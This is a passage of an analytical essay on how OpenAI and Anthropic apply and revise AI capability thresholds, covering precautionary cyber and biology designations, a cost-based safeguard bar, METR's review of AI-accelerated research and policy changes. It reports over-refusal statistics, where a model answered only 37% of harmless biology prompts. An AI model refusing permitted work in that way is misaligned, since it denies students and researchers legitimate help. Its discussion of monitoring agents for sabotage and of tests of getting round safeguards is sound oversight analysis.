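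OpenAI gave a different reason when it rated ChatGPT agent High for biology in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and some of its evidence pointed the other way. The experts it consulted thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months. But earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked important. This is a good reason, because a developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could answer no every time and still end up with a very dangerous model.

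For cyberattacks, OpenAI used what it called canary thresholds. It studied past attacks that did severe harm, found that each required three skills, and chose a benchmark for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing all three benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for the High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level and applied the safeguards for that level.

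The design is useful because failing a canary test is evidence of safety, while passing one only removes that evidence. Noise is still a problem. On the consistency benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, and its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough, scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 problems, the difference is about three attempts. OpenAI also considered other evidence.

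The public can easily lose sight of the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In its documents, OpenAI claims only that the model might reach that level.

### From "cannot rule out" to a firm designation

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case in which a developer later resolved its doubt. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

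On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert views and tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

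The firm designation came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

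OpenAI took 25 days to settle this, whereas Anthropic was still using provisional language about biology more than a year after it activated ASL-3. One likely reason is that a developer can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer to see whether the attack works, but can't let volunteers make a pathogen. Even for Astra, someone had to interpret the definition, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI published come from a browser and an operating system. Treating those examples as enough to meet the threshold was the cautious choice.

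### How likely is likely enough?

A developer could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model if ruling something out means reducing its probability to zero. The developer therefore needs to decide how small a probability it will ignore, and can do so with a simple calculation.

Let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold. If the developer applies the safeguards and the model turns out to be below it, the developer and its users bear the cost of a false alarm, F. If it leaves them off and the model is past the threshold, the result is a miss, with cost M. M counts only the extra loss from not having the safeguards. Applying them has the lower expected cost if

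p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose F is 1 and M is 20, again in invented units. The bar is then 1/21, or about 5%. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is past the threshold, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and applying them has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards, even though it is 90% confident that they aren't needed.

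| F | M | Bar | Apply safeguards if p is 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% | No |
| 3 | 20 | 13.0% | No |

By the same arithmetic, an inconclusive trial can do little to change the probability that a model is past the threshold. Suppose a developer starts at 10% and would consider a model past the threshold if it doubled a novice's odds of success. It runs a trial with a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, the figure Hong and colleagues gave for their own trial, and finds nothing. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if the model had no effect. The probability therefore falls only to about 7%, still above the 5% bar. If a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect had found nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 1%, and the developer could reasonably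 have left the safeguards off.

### Where the rule falls short

With a bar of 5%, a developer may apply the rule to nearly everything it releases. Anthropic expected something like this. A note to its policy warned that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. OpenAI repeated its ChatGPT agent reasoning almost word for word for GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2026 it extended the High safeguards for cyberattacks to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later gave both High ratings to GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its quick models for everyday use.

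This need not be a mistake, since models have improved and safeguards that take few resources may be worth having on all of them. The rule also distinguished between models at first. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but left it under the lower ASL-2 protections because its results had not come close to the threshold. Once every new model gets the same rating, though, staff and outsiders can no longer use the rating to see which models need the most attention.

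The harm from false alarms also accumulates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests how models respond to biology questions. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that an Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless prompts in October 2026 and 57% by early November. Some of those refusals may have been unrelated to a designation, but they hinder students and medical researchers either way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also block tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer should therefore set a date for reviewing each precautionary designation and name the evidence that would end it. Anthropic said that it might lift the ASL-3 protections but did not say when it would decide.

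The developer usually estimates all three numbers itself, and a low value for M makes the safeguards look unnecessary. With M at 5 instead of 20, the bar rises to about 17%, and the model with a 10% chance of being dangerous no longer gets them. A company that counts only its own losses, or wants to avoid expensive safeguards, will tend to set M too low. Even honest estimates vary widely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes experts who still disagree about how worried to be, partly because nobody has yet carried out an attack of the kind they fear.

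The developer doesn't always need an agreed figure for M. If the experts' estimates run from 20 to 1,000 and F is 1, the highest probability any of them would require before applying safeguards is about 5%, so a model with a 10% probability of having crossed the threshold gets the safeguards whichever expert is right. If the decision does depend on M, people who don't profit from the release should choose the value, and the developer should publish it along with p and F.

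A designation also changes what the company has to prove. It can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, so it has to argue that its safeguards work, and the standard for that is often vaguer than the threshold was. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, but leaves open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model. It set no pass mark for tests of this, explaining that the right one would depend on how well it monitored the model and how quickly it could respond to new attacks.

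Astra's release depended heavily on this second judgement. OpenAI reported that, in tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that the model does not refuse, about one in twelve in these tests. It believed that the combined safeguards were sufficient, but did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the designation.

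The developer cannot use the rule to make this judgement, because the rule compares only releasing the model with the safeguards and releasing it without them. If the safeguards prevent half as much harm as the developer thought, M falls from 20 to about 10, and the bar rises to about 9%. Taken literally, the rule then gives the developer less reason to apply weak safeguards, when the developer should be asking whether to release the model at all. The option of withholding the model matters most at the highest thresholds, where the safeguards may not exist yet, and for AI-accelerated research, where people also disagree about what the threshold means.

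## Applying a vague threshold to AI-accelerated research

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. Less than three months later, it told investors that it had met its threshold for that danger. This threshold is harder to apply than the ones for biology and cyberattacks because it partly concerns how fast a whole company's research is moving. Research can speed up gradually while the company is also hiring people, buying computers and changing its methods. Anthropic has this threshold because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in its policy.

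### How the wording changed

From March 2025, Anthropic had two research thresholds. As Anthropic summarises them in its changelog, a model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate entry-level AI research work" and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described the lower threshold as the point where a model could fill the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Version 2.2 in May changed only the security rules, so both thresholds stayed in force until February 2026.

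When version 3.0 replaced that policy, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new document a plan of action and "not a set of commitments". Anthropic amended the research threshold twice in the next five months. In April, it said that most of its changes were clarifications, but that some were substantive and brought the wording closer to its intent. In July, with version 3.4, it settled a question about what would happen if AI tools made research much faster while other sources of progress ran out. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

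By version 3.4, the standard of comparison had risen from one junior researcher to Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic had also switched from measuring the effective compute that goes into a model to measuring "aggregate capabilities", or what models can do overall. It now treats sabotage by its own models as a separate danger with its own threshold. But it no longer has a lower threshold for the speed of research, so the policy has no step between normal operations and the most serious level. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

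### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic can meet the current threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the baseline rate, observed or expected. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

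Doubling the pace is more demanding than it may sound. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double progress.

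The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The July amendment concerned cases where these two baselines differ. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 15 points a year on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Other sources of progress then weaken, so Anthropic would manage only 8 points a year without AI but manages 16 with it. That is double the rate without AI but barely above the earlier pace. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the help from AI and the weakening of other sources might continue to cancel out.

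That is a reasonable way to detect self-reinforcing research progress. But it would miss a different danger in this example, where half of the company's progress already depends on AI and its staff might struggle to check that work. The replacement route would miss it too, because that route requires AI to be able to do all of the research.

### What the evidence showed in 2026

The first risk report under the new policy came out in February. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that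 Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still considered the risk from automated research low, but was noticeably less confident because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

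*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's main estimate that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also reviewed this section, with access to the unredacted version, and published its review on 5 November. It calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to 2.

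In September, Anthropic published ratings of its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share in which Claude could do most of the task from a general instruction, with human oversight, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. It was still some way short of replacing the research staff, but the figures show how much AI use can grow before the replacement route applies.

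### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Also on 5 November, METR published a separate and much broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

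METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, a range that reflects their overall judgement. METR also calculated a narrower estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

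Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, whose training finished between July and October. Anyone relying on released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration inside the company.

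Employees reported much larger effects in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The difference between 12 and 1.9 shows why Anthropic was right to define the threshold by progress rather than productivity.

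METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of this number. It found no sign of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

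The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the test scores differently, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord argues that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4. METR had repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other tests and with some models left out, and almost every version still showed a doubling. But a one-off jump and a lasting increase can look alike over a single year, so Ord's objection remains serious for the index estimate. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the main part of the evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

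### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives 26 October as the date of the company's first public registration statement, which describes its business and risks for investors. Zinner compares the passage on the research threshold in that version of the statement and the two that followed.

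On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

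The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

These statements can both be true because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the pace of progress across models, including models that do not exist yet. Similarly, an engineer watching a rising river could report that the water is below the flood mark and that she expects it to pass the mark tomorrow. If the town's rule is to act when she observes or expects a flood, she should act today. Anthropic's policy also requires action on either an observation or a forecast.

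A good reason to allow forecasts is that test scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic says it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had ended. A company that waits for a full year of doubled progress would take precautions a year late. But Anthropic does not explain in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

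Anthropic announced the determination in its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the filing of 10 November also set the price range for the shares. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, and some investors may welcome the news that its research is speeding up. Neither motive shows that the determination was wrong, but people who follow the safety framework should not have to find a decision this important in a prospectus.

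### How close the numbers were

If the baseline is 15 index points a year, the threshold is 30. The table converts each estimate to this scale to show how close the estimates were to the threshold. This is only an illustration, because the estimates cover different periods and do not all come from the same measure.

| Estimate | Times the baseline | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 | 21 |
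| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 25.5 |
| METR's index estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 28.5 (22.5 to 42) |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 29.6 |
| The threshold | 2 | 30 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | about 30 (19.5 to 45) |

A factor of 1.97 gives 29.6 points a year, less than half a point below 30. METR's overall range is more than 25 points wide, and no available measurement could distinguish 29.6 from 30. Collecting more of the same data would help only slowly, because Anthropic completes just a few major models each year.

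A precautionary rule would have handled this better. If METR's 95% interval is read roughly as a probability range, there was about a 40% chance that the measured pace had at least doubled. Even if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, any chance above one in three would justify applying the safeguards. But Anthropic's policy requires the company to "determine" that it has met the research threshold, so Anthropic could recognise a large chance that it had crossed the threshold and still treat it as uncrossed.

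A lower threshold would also have helped. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that the speedup was at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. If the policy had required some added safeguards at 1.5 times the baseline, Anthropic would have had to start on them by September, without first settling whether the speedup was just below or above 2.

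### The choice of baseline

The result depends at least as much on the baseline as on recent progress. If the correct baseline is 18 points a year instead of 15, the threshold is 36, and a pace of 28.5 is only about 1.6 times the baseline. If the baseline is 12, the threshold is 24, and Anthropic had already passed it.

Such differences are plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data. A baseline that includes the slower period will be lower than one taken from the faster period alone. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured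 against other companies' models, so it may have been partly catching up.

Anthropic's wording suggests a high baseline, because it refers to the fastest extended progress without significant AI help rather than the average. But the policy doesn't name the period, the models or the index. The earlier pace must cover at least three generations of models, while the faster pace has no similar minimum, so a single large jump might count. Anthropic could fix much of this without new science by publishing its baseline and choice of index before the next estimate.

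### How much of the acceleration AI has to cause

Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly caused a "substantial" part of the doubling. If METR's guess of 80% is about right, the condition is easily met. It is less clear what Anthropic would decide if the figure were 40%. "Plausible" is also a low standard, but a sensible one, because many things change at once inside a company and nobody can rerun the year without AI.

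The timing gives some support to METR's view. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours at a time. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. Anthropic had concluded in August that factors other than AI caused the acceleration in 2025, and that its models were then a key factor in keeping progress fast. The two organisations therefore largely agree, although neither can show the public most of the evidence.

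A less obvious ambiguity is what rate Anthropic would expect without AI. The current pace of 28.5 points a year is 13.5 above the baseline of 15. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed 10.8 points and other factors contributed 2.7. Without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at 15 + 2.7 = 17.7 points a year. The current pace is only 1.6 times that rate, and a threshold of twice that rate would be 35.4 points a year.

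On this reading, the separate condition about AI's share would be redundant, since AI is by definition the cause of any doubling relative to the pace without AI. Perhaps Anthropic instead means the rate it would have forecast from the earlier trend, which leaves the threshold at 30. Its wording allows either reading, and METR's estimate falls just short on one and far short on the other. More accurate measurements would not show which reading is right. Anthropic has to decide which comparison better detects self-reinforcing research.

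People who read the same documents also reached different conclusions. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and the company's policy. Most of the researchers closest to the data had leaned against the view that it had done so by July, but progress had continued since then. Both views could be right because they concern different dates, which is another reason for a developer to date every claim about whether it has crossed a threshold.

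### Forecasts that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Zinner points out that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, the evidence most relevant to the determination of 10 November. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

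Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might show other developers how to go faster.

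The worry about a roadmap is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker reason to hide the forecast. Anthropic could publish the pace it expects over the next year, with a range and a date, without explaining how it will achieve it. Competitors would learn that Anthropic expects to move quickly, which it has already told investors. Outsiders could later compare the forecast with the results, and it would be harder for Anthropic to lower its expectations privately when a threshold became inconvenient. If the forecast is too sensitive to publish now, Anthropic could give it to METR and let METR publish it a year later.

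### What follows from meeting the threshold

Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research needed ASL-4 security. Anthropic now pairs the threshold with a list of plans instead. It says it will complete ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to check those logs for signs of sabotage or theft. It also plans to systematically test its models' behaviour and its safeguards against misuse, and to write risk reports on all of this, with outside review. The table of plans sets no deadlines, and Anthropic leaves the details to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and other parts of the policy.

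Some of this work was under way before the determination. Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked all their actions before they took effect. That month the system blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and sent about 50 serious cases a week to human reviewers. This is progress towards the logging plan, but the plan also covers the company's human staff and every critical activity.

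Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says any developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither thieves backed by leading states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not. This may have made it easier to announce that it had crossed the threshold, because doing so did not require it to stop anything.

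The forecast also makes it unclear whether the commitments that use the term "highly capable" apply. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, outside review is compulsory. But the threshold describes a pace of progress, while the definition refers to a model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, and it based its determination on models it expects to build, so it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. The better reading is that a company that says it has met the threshold should follow the rules written for it, and Anthropic could easily clarify that it accepts this reading.

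The same policy is clearer about forecasts elsewhere. Anthropic's commitment to delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors applies when it has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Adding those words to the rule on outside review would make clear that the rule covers forecasts too.

On 5 November, McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own analysis of its pace, including where the company stood against its policy. On 30 November, ABC News reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's next regular risk report is due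 by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. It should state the baseline and the forecast behind the determination, and which of the planned safeguards are already in place.

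## Revising the criteria without abandoning the commitment

Anthropic has rewritten its research threshold twice since February 2026 and will probably have to do so again, at least to clarify which baseline the threshold uses. Every developer that adopts an unfinished framework should expect similar revisions, because finishing the framework requires changing it. But a developer can also use a revision to remove a rule that has become inconvenient, and a changelog will list both kinds of change as updates.

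A revision completes a standard if it settles cases the old wording left open. It corrects the standard if it changes a result the old wording produced because that result served the rule's purpose badly. It weakens the standard if it leaves people less protected than following the old wording would have. Companies rarely say they have weakened a standard, so outsiders need another way to tell.

### How a norm becomes more definite

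The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its "open texture". It arises partly because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and partly because their aim is still indefinite. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up for children's enjoyment. When someone brings a toy car, officials have to decide whether to allow it, and their decision makes both the rule and its aim more definite.

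Capability thresholds have a great deal of open texture. A developer that writes "significantly help" may not have considered a model that improves novices' written plans but not their laboratory work. It will have to decide whether that counts, because the original wording doesn't settle the question. But Hart's argument doesn't give the developer this freedom in clear cases, just as someone who drives a lorry across a park where vehicles are banned can't defend himself by saying that "vehicle" is vague.

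In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson set out conditions for when a norm definite enough to act on counts as a specification of a more general one, such as a duty to respect patients. Both must be norms of the same type, so a requirement can't turn into a permission. Anyone who satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, if we read both as allowing no exceptions. The new norm must also add substance, for example by stating who must act, when, by what means or towards whom, and whatever it adds must be relevant to the old norm.

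A new norm can meet all these conditions and still be a poor choice. Richardson thinks people should choose the specification that best fits and supports the other norms they accept on reflection.

Suppose a swimming club has the rule, "We will not open the pool unless enough lifeguards are on duty to keep swimmers safe." It then rewrites the rule to require one qualified lifeguard for every 25 swimmers. If that ratio is enough to keep swimmers safe, the new rule is a specification, because it is more precise and a club that follows it also follows the original rule.

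A year later, the club finds that glare hides the deep end from lifeguards at the poolside. It now requires one lifeguard for every 30 swimmers, and one lifeguard must sit in a raised chair at the deep end. With 28 swimmers and one lifeguard in the chair, the club would meet the new rule but break last year's, so the new rule isn't just a more specific version of last year's. But if swimmers are at least as safe as before, it is still a more specific version of the original rule, and the club has corrected its standard even though it now needs fewer lifeguards.

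Then the club runs short of money and writes, "We will aim to have enough lifeguards and will publish each month how many were on duty." This replaces a condition for opening with an aim and a duty to report, so the club could follow the new rule and open with no lifeguards. It might have a good reason to adopt a different rule, for instance that children swim in the river whenever the pool is closed, but it should tell parents that it has done so.

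### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped that language in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to GovAI, it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the more modest commitments it still makes on its own.

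Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for a model that could do the work of the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that even well-funded groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require security at about Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. According to GovAI, that level would protect a model's weights from theft by states, and the old policy committed Anthropic to it as the ASL-4 security standard.

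Version 3.0 also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will grade itself on the roadmap's goals, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It must cover every released model and any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. Anthropic must describe its tests and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If the report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and Anthropic must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

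Under Richardson's conditions, this doesn't specify the old promise, because Anthropic could publish every report on time, state in one of them that the risk was unacceptable, and carry on. Anthropic argues that the change serves a deeper purpose, because a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to careless ones. Even if that argument is correct, version 3.0 replaced the promise, as the swimming club did.

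### Sorting the other changes

Most of Anthropic's revisions contain several changes of different kinds, so a single label for a whole version is misleading.

| Version | Change | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold margin between a warning sign and the danger | Corrects a rule nobody could apply, but leaves the size of the margin open |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | Weakens |
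| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | Replaces |
| 3.0 | Moved protection against theft by states into the industry recommendations | Weakens |
| 3.0 | Added sabotage by AI models, risk reports and the roadmap | Strengthens |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Explained what doubling the pace of progress means | Mostly completes |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Strengthens |
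| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | A correction, by Anthropic's account |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report | Strengthens |
| 3.4 | Gave the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weakens an internal check |

The change to the sixfold margin followed a lapse. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the margin. Some tests also lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A company that lowers a standard after missing it may have learned something or may be excusing itself. Here the explanation is convincing, because Anthropic could not confidently predict how far a model was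 from a threshold, and a margin nobody can measure gives no protection. Anthropic responded differently to the weak tests, by starting to track the gaps.

Version 2.2 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. That makes a leak less likely, but a single employee who posted the weights online would still give everybody an unguarded model.

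Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it in a footnote, eight days before it activated ASL-3. While preparing to comply, it may have realised that the old wording required something pointless, or that it could not comply in time. Either explanation is consistent with the account of Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0. He has written that people at the company interpreted ASL-3 security in different ways, including one that was achievable but undemanding and another that was demanding but out of reach.

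Version 3.0 also came shortly before a requirement of the old policy might have taken effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the requirement that came with it, a written case on misaligned goals. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. It was therefore doing much of the work the written case would have required, but the policy no longer obliged it to.

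The later versions mostly tidy up or strengthen the new system. The exception is that fewer employees can now read the full risk report, though Anthropic's policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important. Anthropic explains that the company is growing and that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. That is a good reason, and 200 readers are still a substantial check if Anthropic doesn't choose only the people least likely to object. Version 3.4 also allows different outside reviewers to read different parts of a report. Each may know their own part better, but perhaps none will be able to judge the overall risk.

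The only explanation in the version 3.3 changelog is that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare the old and new texts to see whether the threshold has become easier or harder to reach. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons and the ongoing assessment of cyberattacks, and GovAI found no explanation for that change.

### When the consequences discourage the finding

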